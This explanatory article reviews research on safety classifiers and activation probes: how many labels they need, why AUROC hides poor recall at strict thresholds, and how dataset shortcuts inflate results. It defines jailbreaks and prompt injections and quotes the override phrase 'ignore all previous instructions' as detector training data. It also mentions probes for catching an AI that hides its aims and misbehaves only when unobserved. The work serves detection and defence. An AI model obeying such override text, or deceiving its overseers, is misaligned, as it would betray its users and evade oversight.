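# How many labels a safety classifier needs, and whether small probes learn harm or the benchmark

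## What safety classifiers are and how they are scored

A safety classifier is a model that scores a text for harm, so that a system can block the text, flag it or pass it to a person for review. AI companies run these classifiers on the messages people send to chatbots and on the chatbots' answers, and websites run them on comments. What counts as harm depends on the system. Toxic text is openly abusive. A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get a language model past its own safeguards, for instance by presenting a dangerous request as role-play. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model handles for a user, such as an e-mail or a web page, so that the model carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. Some detectors treat jailbreaks and injections as one category, but Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) point out in *PromptShield* that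 an injection, such as one that makes an e-mail assistant send spam, need not break any of the model's safety rules.

Developers train these classifiers on labels, which are examples that someone has marked harmful or harmless. Labels cost money, and Wu and Wei (2026) note in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* that a probe, the cheapest kind of classifier, needs new ones for every new model and every new area of harm. Researchers therefore want to know how few labels are enough. Some papers report that a small classifier trained on fewer than a hundred labels beats much larger models. Others find that such classifiers have learned the quirks of one dataset and fail on the next. Both findings can be true, and understanding how requires knowing what the classifiers are and what their scores measure.

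### Three kinds of classifier and what they cost

A fine-tuned text classifier is a general-purpose language model, usually a small one, that has been trained further on labelled examples to output a harm score. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Fastino Labs with 0.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It processes the whole text in a single pass, which took 26 milliseconds for a short text on a data-centre graphics chip.

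A guard model is a separate language model that developers train or prompt to judge whether a text is safe. In the same speed test, one with 8 billion parameters took 426 milliseconds, partly because of its size and partly because a guard model writes its verdict piece by piece, with another pass through the network for each piece. ShieldGemma, which has 27 billion parameters but gives a one-word answer, took just 85 milliseconds. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) says current guard models usually have 1 to 9 billion parameters, which in practice means they need a graphics processor; on an ordinary processor, a verdict takes on the order of seconds.

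It is less clear whether the extra size improves accuracy. On five benchmarks of harmful prompts, GLiGuard's F1 score, which balances missed harm against false alarms, was within 1.7 points of the best guard model's and 18 points above ShieldGemma's. However, the comparison comes from GLiGuard's developers, and one of the five benchmarks belongs to the same collection as its training data.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that monitoring all traffic with a second language model can double the cost of a service if the two models are about equally capable. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give a smaller increase of about 25% for a smaller Claude model filtering the prompts of a larger one.

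The probe avoids most of this expense by reusing work that the larger model has already done. While a language model processes a text, it turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, and it recomputes that list at every layer of the network. These numbers are its activations. A linear probe takes one such list and computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, which may come from the last token of the prompt at one chosen layer or be an average over all the tokens. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses the average. The list w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts this sum up or down. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, so p serves as an estimated probability that the text is harmful.

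A linear probe has few weights because training only has to find w and b. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, h has 3,584 entries, so the probe has 3,584 weights. A variant that reads every layer has 100,352. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes hundreds of thousands of arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion parameters.

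A probe may need fewer labels because it has few weights and the language model has already processed the text. But 3,584 weights are still far more than a hundred labelled examples. A linear classifier with more weights than examples can almost always separate those examples perfectly, even if their labels were assigned at random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights during training, and a probe should be judged by its scores on texts it was not fitted to rather than by its fit to the training set.

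### Recall, false positives and AUROC

To turn scores into decisions, somebody picks a threshold, and the system acts on any example that scores above it. Recall, which security papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful examples that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either.

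Suppose a classifier has scored ten texts, five harmful and five harmless.

| Score | True label | Harmless texts with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | harmful | 5 |
| 0.90 | harmless | |
| 0.85 | harmful | 4 |
| 0.80 | harmful | 4 |
| 0.62 | harmful | 4 |
| 0.50 | harmless | |
| 0.41 | harmful | 3 |
| 0.30 | harmless | |
| 0.15 | harmless | |
| 0.05 | harmless | |

With the threshold at 0.60, the classifier flags four of the five harmful texts, a recall of 80%, and one of the five harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Removing that false positive requires a threshold above 0.90. The classifier then flags only the harmful text that scored 0.94, and recall drops to 20%.

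AUROC sums up the ranking without any threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Five harmful and five harmless texts make 25 pairs. The last column of the table counts the pairs in which the harmful text comes out ahead: 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 20. The AUROC is 20/25, or 0.80. (A tie would count as half.)

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold is lowered from the top. Each harmless text adds a strip under the curve that is one fifth wide and as tall as the recall reached by that point. The five heights are 0.2, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, so the total area is a fifth of their sum, which is again 0.80.

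AUROC is a flawed measure of a filter because all the thresholds that keep false positives under 1% lie in a strip one hundredth wide, which can add at most 0.01 to the total. If 20 of 1,000 harmless texts score above every harmful text and the other 980 score below every harmful text, the AUROC is 0.98. But a threshold that allows ten false alarms, a rate of 1%, catches none of the harmful texts.

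Operators need thresholds that strict because nearly all real traffic is harmless. On a service with a million harmless messages a day, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. In experiments at Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

The gap between the two measures is about as large in practice as in the invented case. Jacob and colleagues trained a small text classifier to detect prompt injections and got an AUROC of 0.942, with a recall of 7.6% at a 1% false-positive rate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter guard model on harmful requests and reported an AUROC of 0.94 and a recall of 30%. The test sets differ, so these results can't show which classifier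 is better, but they do show that an AUROC of about 0.94 can accompany very different levels of recall.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) examined the same gap across twelve families of jailbreak. Its linear probe on Llama-2, trained on 1,600 labels, had a mean AUROC of 0.950 but caught only 36% of attacks at a nominal 1% false-positive rate and 70% at 5%. Another detector, which compares each prompt with a bank of reference prompts, caught 11% of one attack family at a 5.4% false-positive rate and all of it at 7.6%, because that family's scores were clustered just below the stricter threshold. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so which side of a particular threshold those scores fall on has little effect on it.

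### Shortcuts, and tests that miss them

A second problem is in the test data, and changing the metric doesn't fix it. Suppose a developer collects harmful texts from a jailbreak forum and harmless ones from office e-mail. The forum posts are full of slang and model names, while the e-mails open with a greeting and close with a job title. Any cue to a text's source now predicts its label, so a classifier can score very well by detecting greetings. Such a cue is called a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has no stable link to harm. In use, this classifier would pass a polite request for help with a poison and flag two hobbyists chatting about graphics cards.

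The usual test would not expose this. An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same sources as the training data, here more forum posts and more e-mails, and among these the greeting predicts the label as well as ever. An out-of-distribution test uses sources or attack types absent from training, say harmful requests that arrive by e-mail. There the classifier has to rely on something other than the source. (Researchers with several datasets at hand can train on all but one and test on the one left out.)

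Real datasets contain cues as trivial as greetings. AdvBench is a standard collection of harmful instructions, and Alpaca is a standard collection of ordinary ones. Llorente-Saguer found that the final punctuation mark alone separates the two almost perfectly, and stripped it from every prompt before fitting any probe. Many prompt injections contain a phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions", so Jacob and colleagues used ten such phrases in training and eleven different ones in the test, in case the detector memorised the wording. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind made all their test sets differ in distribution from the training data.

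A sound classifier can still perform badly because its threshold depends on the sample of harmless text used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from a curated set of instructions to choose thresholds that should have given a 5% false-positive rate. The linear probe then flagged between 12% and 20% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the underlying language model. Chance variation in so small a calibration sample could explain a rate of about 9%, but is unlikely to explain 20%.

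### Two questions about a learning curve

A learning curve plots a classifier's error against the number of training labels. Wu and Wei measure a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 0. The curve's speed is how many labels it takes to bring the error most of the way down, and its floor is the error at which further labels stop helping. The claim in a paper that a few dozen labels are enough is about speed, since it means that the curve flattened early on that paper's test set.

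The error on the vertical axis may not be the one that matters in use, and the choice of metric can change how many labels look sufficient. Jacob and colleagues trained their largest prompt-injection detector on 1,000 labels and again on 20,000. AUROC rose from 0.981 to 0.998, and a developer watching only that number might well have stopped at 1,000. But recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from 28% to 65%, and had already reached 60% at 5,000 labels. These recalls are somewhat high because the team chose its thresholds using the test data, as it admits, but that applies to every point on the curve.

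Shortcuts also make it harder to interpret how quickly a classifier learns. A curve that drops steeply may mean that the task is easy, or that the language model's activations already mark harm so clearly that a few labels are enough to find it, but a shortcut produces the same drop. A classifier needs perhaps ten labels to find a greeting that appears in every harmless text and in no harmful one. If it had to learn harm from examples alone, ten would cover very little of the range of harmful topics and phrasings. A more obvious flaw in a dataset therefore makes a classifier seem to need fewer labels.

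Wu and Wei trained a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that uses only which words and two-word phrases occur in a text, on each of 14 public safety datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. On the same datasets, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached a median AUROC of 0.90 with 32 labels. A high score on these datasets therefore doesn't show whether a probe detects harm or vocabulary. Nor does the baseline's performance prove that the probe uses a shortcut, since harmful requests really do mention weapons and poisons more often than harmless ones.

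Probes that learn from few labels can also do reasonably well on a harder test. After removing the punctuation cue, Llorente-Saguer fitted probes to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts on each of twelve small language models. The test set combined new prompts from the training sources with three datasets not used in training, one of which consisted of harmless questions that sound dangerous. The best method averaged an AUROC of 0.982 and a recall of 80% at a 1% false-positive rate. All the prompts were single, cleanly formatted messages in English, much tidier than what a deployed filter receives.

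## A probe trained on fewer than a hundred examples that beat GPT-4o

*Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models* (Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues, 2024), from IBM and its subsidiary Neudesic, makes the plainest claim that a few dozen labels are enough. Its method, Layer Enhanced Classification (LEC), trains linear probes on small open models. The paper compares these probes with GPT-4o, then one of the strongest general-purpose models, and with guard models built for safety classification. A probe on a model with half a billion parameters needed 15 labels to overtake GPT-4o at telling safe messages from unsafe ones.

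### How the method works

The small model, here Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and 24 layers, processes a message in the ordinary way, and nothing in its prompt mentions safety. LEC takes the activations at one layer, a list h of 896 numbers, and fits 896 weights and a constant. Each harmful training text gets the target y = +1 and each harmless one y = −1. The fitting routine then finds the w and b that minimise

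Σ(y − w·h − b)² + α‖w‖²

The first term adds up the squared misses over the training texts. The second is the usual penalty on large weights, for which the team set α to 10. A new text counts as unsafe if w·h + b comes out above zero. (The team describes this as penalised logistic regression, but the software routine it names, scikit-learn's RidgeClassifier, fits the least-squares version above, and its output is not a probability.)

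Sawtell and colleagues fitted a probe at every layer to find the best one, which was usually somewhere in the middle. An operator can then delete the layers above it. Cutting Qwen off at layer 12 leaves 64% of its parameters.

Their explanation is that middle layers represent what a text is about, while later ones prepare the next word. Newer results support this only in part. In *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a probe for harmful behaviour by AI agents did best at layer 22 of 36, with an F1 of 80.9, compared with 79.0 at the last layer. But *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) found that later layers did better in models trained to follow instructions. It also found that changing the layer shifted accuracy by about 3 points, compared with about 8 for changing the model.

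### What the probes scored

For each task, the team drew 5,000 examples, trained on samples of 5 to 3,000 of them, and tested on 1,700 others. They measured performance with weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size. The F1 of a class is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the examples the classifier assigns to the class that belong to it, and R is the share of the class that the classifier finds.

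| Task | Activations from | Layer | Labels needed to pass GPT-4o | F1 at that point | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe content (GPT-4o: 0.82) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12 of 24 | 15 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24 of 24 | 35 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| | Llama Guard 3 1B | 7 of 16 | 55 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| | Llama Guard 3 1B | 16 of 16 | 15 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Prompt injection (GPT-4o: 0.92) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1 of 24 | 900 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
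| | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 12 of 24 | 55 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 24 of 24 | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The specialised models did worse than GPT-4o. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 0.65 with 1 billion parameters and 0.71 with 8 billion, and Protect AI's prompt-injection detector scored 0.73. The Qwen probe at layer 12 outscored all three with five labels.

The table's small label counts and high scores come from different probes. A probe trained on fifteen labels reached an F1 of 0.87, while reaching 0.95 took a larger training set. Even at 0.95, the probe misjudges about one text in twenty. If those errors fall evenly on both classes, it flags 5% of harmless messages, fifty times the 0.1% rate at which Anthropic's researchers set their thresholds.

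The label counts are also fragile. On prompt injection, the probe needed 55 labels at layer 12 and 1,000 at the last layer to beat GPT-4o's F1 of 0.92. This gap is weaker evidence for middle layers than it appears, because the learning curves are nearly flat around 0.92 and a one-point difference in F1 can mean hundreds of labels. At 55 labels, the probe's lead disappears when both scores are rounded to two decimals, and chance alone would move a score on 1,700 texts by about 0.7 points. The team also compared layers on those same 1,700 texts, which favours whichever layer scored well on them by chance. Somebody with only 55 labels could not pick a layer that way.

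A Qwen probe trained on 35 labels scored 0.45 at sorting messages into 66 categories (65 kinds of harm plus "safe"), compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o, but this result is less impressive than it sounds. About half of the 35 examples were safe, so they covered at most about a quarter of the harm categories. Half the test set is also safe, so a classifier that separated safe from unsafe messages perfectly but always named the wrong harm would score 0.50.

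### Two classes from two sources

In the content-safety test, all 2,500 unsafe messages came from one dataset and all 2,500 safe messages came from another. The unsafe ones came from SALAD, a benchmark built from 21,318 harmful questions (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *SALAD-Bench*). A single fine-tuned copy of GPT-3.5 wrote 15,433 (72%) of those questions from one prompt template, which asked for detailed questions about the methods and tools of a given kind of wrongdoing. The safe ones came from a million chatbot conversations gathered from a public website (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*). Real people wrote the questions in those conversations, mostly about coding and software.

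The harmful class consists largely of tidy, machine-written questions about crime, while the harmless class consists of messages people typed into a free chatbot in 2023, many of them about programming, so the classes differ in sentence form and topic as well as harm. Sawtell and colleagues split the combined pool at random, so each class in the test set comes from the same source as in training. A probe that had learned to recognise how GPT-3.5 phrases questions would therefore do very well on the test. Activations do carry that kind of information. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), classifiers used a model's activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from with 86% to 97% accuracy.

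The LEC probes may still have learned to detect harm. GPT-4o scored 0.82 with no chance to learn the sources, so the labels do follow harm as it is ordinarily understood. But the probes' results could come from learning either harm or the sources. A better test was possible because the chatbot collection also contains 54,427 conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged. Comparing harmful messages from those conversations with harmless ones from the same website would have removed most of the differences in style.

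The moderation tool also causes a smaller problem. The team counted an LMSYS message as safe if the tool had not flagged it, but Zheng and colleagues had found many harmful conversations that the tool missed. The scoring therefore penalises GPT-4o for correctly objecting to one of these, and credits a probe that calls it safe only because it recognises the website.

The prompt-injection data come from a single source but have a comparable flaw. Sharma, Gupta and Grossman (2024), in *SPML*, had GPT-4 write both safe messages that stayed within a chatbot's system prompt and attacks that contradicted it, often by adapting a known jailbreak. The team then added a closing question to the attacks to show whether they had worked, such as asking a renamed chatbot who it was, but added none to the safe messages. The probe on Qwen's first layer eventually reached 0.96 on these data. At that depth the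 model has combined the words of a message only once, so fairly shallow features must separate most of the attacks from the safe messages.

### A trained probe against an untrained judge

GPT-4o worked zero-shot, with no labelled examples. Its prompt listed categories of unsafe content and asked for a verdict. The probe was trained on the benchmark's own labels, and SALAD's definition of unsafe content is unusual. It includes gambling, multi-level marketing, and medical and legal advice, along with terrorism and child abuse. A sensible judge might let many questions about marketing schemes through. A judge that never flagged a safe message but passed 35% of the SALAD questions would score 0.82, the same as GPT-4o. In principle, then, disagreement about the definition could account for the whole 13-point gap between GPT-4o and the best Qwen probe. So could the source cues, which only a trained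 classifier can pick up. The published scores don't show how much each contributed.

The Llama Guard rows of the table give a cleaner comparison because the underlying model is the same. Used as intended, the 1-billion-parameter version scored 0.65. A probe on its activations reached 0.77 with 15 labels and 0.96 at most. The model had already computed the information needed to separate the two classes, but its verdicts did not reflect that information. Here too, though, the probe had the benefit of the labels, and the sources were just as easy to tell apart.

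LEC extends a method from Buckmann and Hill (2024), whose paper *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers* came closer to separating the effects. They compared zero-shot GPT-4 with probes on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in 17 sentence-classification tasks. They also fitted a restricted version that used only the model's scores for the possible answers, such as "Yes" and "No". Labels can improve that version only by moving the boundary between answers. On several tasks it clearly beat the model's untrained answers, and the probe on the full activations did better still, so the labels both corrected the boundary and added new information.

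The number of labels the probe needed to pass GPT-4 varied widely by task. It needed two examples per class to recognise clickbait headlines and one per class to judge whether a tweet was for or against atheism. Four headlines are too few to teach a probe what clickbait is, so GPT-4's definition probably differed from the annotators'. The two tasks closest to safety, in which both classes are tweets, required many more labels. The probe needed about 125 to pass GPT-4's accuracy of 0.69 on hateful tweets and about 250 to pass 0.70 on offensive ones. LEC's 15 labels look much less typical beside these counts, although the models and metrics differ.

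A fair baseline would get the same labels as the probe. Sawtell and colleagues could have put the 15 or 55 training examples in GPT-4o's prompt, along with SALAD's definitions, and fine-tuned Llama Guard on the same examples. They acknowledge that they left the baselines unmodified. A bag-of-words baseline trained on those examples would have shown how well the labels can be predicted from vocabulary alone.

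The evidence is mixed on how much examples would have helped GPT-4o. When Zheng and colleagues added one example to a moderation prompt, GPT-3.5's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but GPT-4's fell from 0.71 to 0.69, on a test of only 110 messages. One example is far fewer than 55, though, and we can infer little from this result about a model that has to learn a benchmark's unusual definitions.

### Eighty examples, and five

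Google researchers made a similar claim in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann et al., 2023), the year before LEC's forerunner appeared. They used prompt-tuning, which leaves a language model unchanged and learns a few artificial tokens to place in front of its input. A 62-billion-parameter PaLM model prompt-tuned on 80 examples scored an F1 of 0.77 on offensive messages that people had written to fool a classifier. An older model fine-tuned on 24,000 examples had scored 0.67.

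They also gave the same PaLM model 6 or 12 examples in its prompt, which is close to the fair baseline that LEC lacks. Tuning on 80 examples beat prompting on four of five dialogue datasets, by 6 to 15 points, and lost by 2 on the fifth. The comparison was still uneven, because models at that time could not fit 80 examples in a prompt.

Increasing the number of labels from 80 to 2,000 raised PaLM's F1 from 0.77 to 0.91 on the messages written to fool a classifier. The smaller T5 XXL model, with 11 billion parameters, rose from 0.18 to 0.91, so how many labels are enough depends heavily on the model. On comments from a single newspaper's website, where the classifier couldn't infer the label from the source, AUROCs for seven kinds of unhealthy comment ranged from 0.63 to 0.84 with 80 labels and from 0.77 to 0.90 with 2,000. The count of 80 leaves out another 500 labelled examples that the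 team used to decide when to stop training in both the dialogue and the comment experiments.

When a developer has very few labels, it also matters which ones they are. In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2023), Balashankar, Ma and colleagues started from a PaLM model already trained on four kinds of moral judgement and added five examples of a fifth. When the fifth kind was harm, the model scored an average F1 of 31.0 before it saw any of the new examples and 31.6 after five random ones. Choosing the five deliberately lowered the score, to 9.0 when they closely resembled the older training data and to 16.7 when they were as unlike each other as possible.

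These are extreme choices, and random draws varied much less. But a company cannot choose its first examples of a new attack. They come from users or testers, and five reports of the same incident are not a random sample. To compensate, the researchers added 100 similar examples from the four older kinds of judgement, which raised the random case to 38.4 and the worst case to 32.7. That works for a developer who already has many labels for related harms.

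LEC's curves show the same instability. On prompt injection, performance dropped sharply at around 40 training examples in every model and at every layer, as one would expect if all the probes had shared an unlucky sample. Sawtell and colleagues attribute the drop to the variability of small datasets. Averaging over ten different splits of the data smoothed it out, and they recommend doing this when there are fewer than 100 labels.

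### One layer in eight domains and sixteen languages

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues make a broader claim for the single-layer probe in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, a paper at the 2026 conference of the European Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested the probe in eight domains, including finance, law and social media, in sixteen languages, and on prompt injections and subtle hate speech.

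They chose the layer more carefully than LEC's developers did. At each layer they computed the direction

w = S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the average activations of unsafe and safe texts and S measures how much activations vary within each class. This direction separates the averages while discounting numbers that fluctuate anyway. They kept the layer where it gave the highest AUROC on 100 validation labels, and then trained an ordinary linear probe there on 500 labels, or 200 for each language. The test texts played no part in the choice.

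Probes on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached an F1 of 0.99 in finance, about 0.8 on social media and 0.75 on hate speech. For hate speech, going from 500 labels to 10,000 added only a point. The best guard model in finance scored 0.875. Another guard model, ShieldGemma, scored 0.000 in both finance and law, so it did not correctly flag a single unsafe text in either. Weak language skills are unlikely to explain this. "Unsafe" in these domains means a breach of particular industry policies, and the probes had 500 labels to learn them from.

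Vocabulary may account for much of the rest. BERT, an older text model, first looks up a stored list of numbers for each piece of a word, before any layer relates the words to one another. A probe on these initial numbers had an AUROC of 0.97 for education and 0.98 for human resources, and probes on later layers did no better. For hate speech, the AUROC rose from 0.73 on the initial numbers to 0.79 at the best layer, so context helped somewhat there.

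The paper also presents a test meant to show that the model uses the probe's direction, w, to decide what is safe. The researchers took unsafe texts that the probe had caught, moved their activations a distance a against w, and ran the same probe on the result. Nearly all the texts flipped to "safe", while subtracting a random direction changed almost nothing. Both results follow from arithmetic. Moving the activations this way lowers the probe's score by a‖w‖, so every text must flip once a is large enough, whatever w represents. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to w, so subtracting it barely affects the score. A test of the model would have to put the altered activations back into the model and see whether its answers changed.

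Ermellino and colleagues trained a new probe for each domain and each language, and tested each one on other texts from the same dataset. They did this deliberately, arguing that what counts as safe differs between settings. The training method therefore carried over from finance to law, but it needed 600 new labels per domain, or 4,800 for all eight, and another 4,800 for the languages. Each of the eight domain probes also has its own direction, and these need not resemble one another, so the "single direction" in the title holds within a domain at most. They didn't test whether a probe trained on finance would catch a harmful legal request, which they could have done without new labels by running the finance probe on the law prompts.

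## Training with one to ten harmful examples

A developer who has just discovered a new kind of harm may have three examples of it and millions of ordinary messages. LEC trained on about equal numbers of each, which would leave nearly all the ordinary messages unused. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether many ordinary examples can make up for a shortage of positive ones, meaning examples of whatever the probe has to find. They ultimately want to detect misbehaviour by an AI model that hides its aims and acts on them only when it expects not to be caught, which means its developers see very few cases.

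### Spam and lies as stand-ins

The first of two stand-ins for such misbehaviour was spam. Gemma-2-9b, an open model with about 9 billion parameters, processed e-mails from the public Enron-Spam collection, and probes on its activations had to separate the spam from 1,750 ordinary e-mails.

The second was lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote prompts that give a model a reason to misstate a fact, for example in a press statement. Neutral prompts also ask the model about the fact several times, and if its answers agree, they count as its belief. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie only if it contradicts that belief, so honest mistakes are excluded. Tyagi and Heimersheim ran these prompts on Llama-3.3-70B and trained probes on its activations, with 340 negative examples.

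They compared thirteen probes, most of them linear, and trained each one in two ways. Balanced training used as many negative examples as positive ones, and imbalanced training used all the negatives. When fitting the linear probes, they gave the two classes equal total weight so that the larger class wouldn't dominate. With three spam e-mails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam e-mail counts about 583 times as much as an ordinary one.

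The table shows the gain from imbalanced training, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC. The last two rows come from a transfer test that used probes trained on e-mail to detect spam in text messages.

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron e-mail | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
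| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With one to ten positives, the extra negatives helped on both main tasks. With 50 to 150, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared, but the gain in recall on MASK was slightly larger. Recall at a strict threshold is closer to what an operator needs than AUROC is.

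A simplified probe shows why the benefit should shrink. Suppose the probe scores texts along the line from the average negative example to the average positive one, and both classes vary equally. The random error in that line is then proportional to

1/n₊ + 1/n₋

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. Three of each give 0.67, and three positives with 1,750 negatives give 0.33, the same as six of each. For this probe, then, unlimited negatives are worth at most a doubling of the positives. With 100 positives the error still falls by nearly half, from 0.020 to 0.011, but it was already small. Other probes can gain more, because ordinary texts also reveal which activations fluctuate for reasons that have nothing to do with the label.

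### Why the gain may not carry over to text messages

Tyagi and Heimersheim call the text-message results inconclusive. The loss of recall is small, but the way the e-mail collection was put together could plausibly explain it. In *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* (2006), Metsis, Androutsopoulos and Paliouras combined harmless messages from the mailboxes of particular employees of Enron, an American energy company, with spam from elsewhere. According to *Spam Mails Dataset* (2025), a record of the data at TU Wien, the harmless messages came mainly from six mailboxes, and the spam came from several public collections and the researchers' own mail.

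Source and label therefore coincide, as they did in LEC's content-safety test. With 1,700 more Enron e-mails, a probe learns much more about six people's correspondence. This helps a lot on other Enron mail but not on text messages, where neither the spam nor the rest resembles the Enron mailboxes. Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test this explanation. Doing so would require harmless mail from another company.

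The transfer is also hard in itself. In *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015), ordinary bag-of-words classifiers trained on Enron e-mail did no better than chance on text messages, and vice versa. A probe that clearly beats chance on this transfer must have learned more than the vocabulary of e-mail spam.

### Whether a handful is reliable

The paper also appeared under a milder title, *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, with an almost identical abstract. In the discussion, Tyagi and Heimersheim make a still milder claim, that it may be possible to train useful probes from very few positive examples if negatives are abundant. They set no score that a probe must reach to count as reliable. The gains in the table are differences between two ways of training, which can be large even if both produce a poor probe.

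Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, as they acknowledge, and their filtering made the task easier. They asked Gemma whether each e-mail was spam, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". They kept a spam e-mail in the evaluation set only if "Yes" scored higher, and an ordinary one only if "No" did. The probes were therefore tested only on e-mails that Gemma had already classified correctly from a short prompt. On those e-mails, the difference between Gemma's two scores has an AUROC of exactly 1, because it is positive for every spam e-mail and negative for every other e-mail.

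The filter removed messages that the underlying model misjudged. This makes sense for a probe meant to catch a deceptive model, because the probe is supposed to detect information that the model has but may not report truthfully when asked. But a classifier for harmful requests also has to handle the messages that the model misjudges.

MASK is closer to the intended use, and its filtering is easier to defend because the probe data includes only questions that Llama answered correctly when it wasn't under pressure. The labels are less certain. Ren and colleagues used a language model to classify the answers, and its labels matched their manual ones on 86.4% of 150 examples. If the positive labels were wrong as often as the two sets of labels disagreed, about a third of training sets with three positives would contain at least one mistake. One wrong label among three could ruin a probe, whereas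 a probe trained on 150 positives can average out a few.

The test sets contained equal numbers of positives and negatives. This does not bias AUROC or recall at a fixed false-positive rate, since neither depends on the proportion of positives, but the results don't show how many flags would be wrong in use. On a balanced test set, a probe with 50% recall at a 1% false-positive rate is correct in 98% of its flags. If only one message in 10,000 is harmful, the same probe catches 50 of the 100 harmful messages in a million and also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 200 is correct.

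The word "reliable" also overstates the result for a developer who has only one set of three harmful examples. The published gains are averages over ten random draws and over the five probes that turned out best, which the developer could not identify from three positives. The positives were also random samples from the same collection as the test set, unlike the first reports of a new attack.

### Generating more positives

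When positive examples are scarce, a language model can write more. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real spam e-mails and asked for up to five new ones at a time, with all the earlier ones in the prompt. The software rejected any batch that contained an exact duplicate.

Doubling the number of positives in this way raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104 on average across the five best probes, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. Doubling worked best for those five probes, but tripling worked best on average across all thirteen. The best factor is therefore uncertain, and a developer with five real examples has too little data to determine it.

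Performance fell when generated e-mails brought the total to 10 or 20 times the number of real ones, especially when there were very few real ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes had begun to learn the style of GPT-4o-mini. The paper describes the procedure only for factors of two to five, so it is unclear how the larger sets were made.

It is easy to see how that could happen. All the generated texts are spam and none of the ordinary e-mails are generated, so any habit of the generator, such as a favourite opening or unusually tidy paragraphs, predicts the label. Let r, g and h be the average activations of real spam, generated spam and ordinary mail, and let u be the factor by which generation multiplies the positives. The simplified probe from above then points along

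(r − h) + (1 − 1/u)(g − r)

The first term is the difference the classifier should learn. The second is the difference between generated and real spam, which doesn't help classify real mail. Its coefficient is 0.5 when u is 2 and 0.95 when u is 20. If the developer started with three real positives, a u of 20 means that 57 of the 60 positives are generated. Adding generated texts reduces random error only if they differ from one another, and Tyagi and Heimersheim found on reading theirs that some were highly similar.

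The probes' results partly fit this account. Probes that compare a text with the two class averages got much worse as the generated share grew, while ordinary linear probes improved moderately and then levelled off. But one group kept improving even at 10 and 20 times, and it is unclear why. These probes first convert the activations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once, and use only the 1,024 that differ most between the classes.

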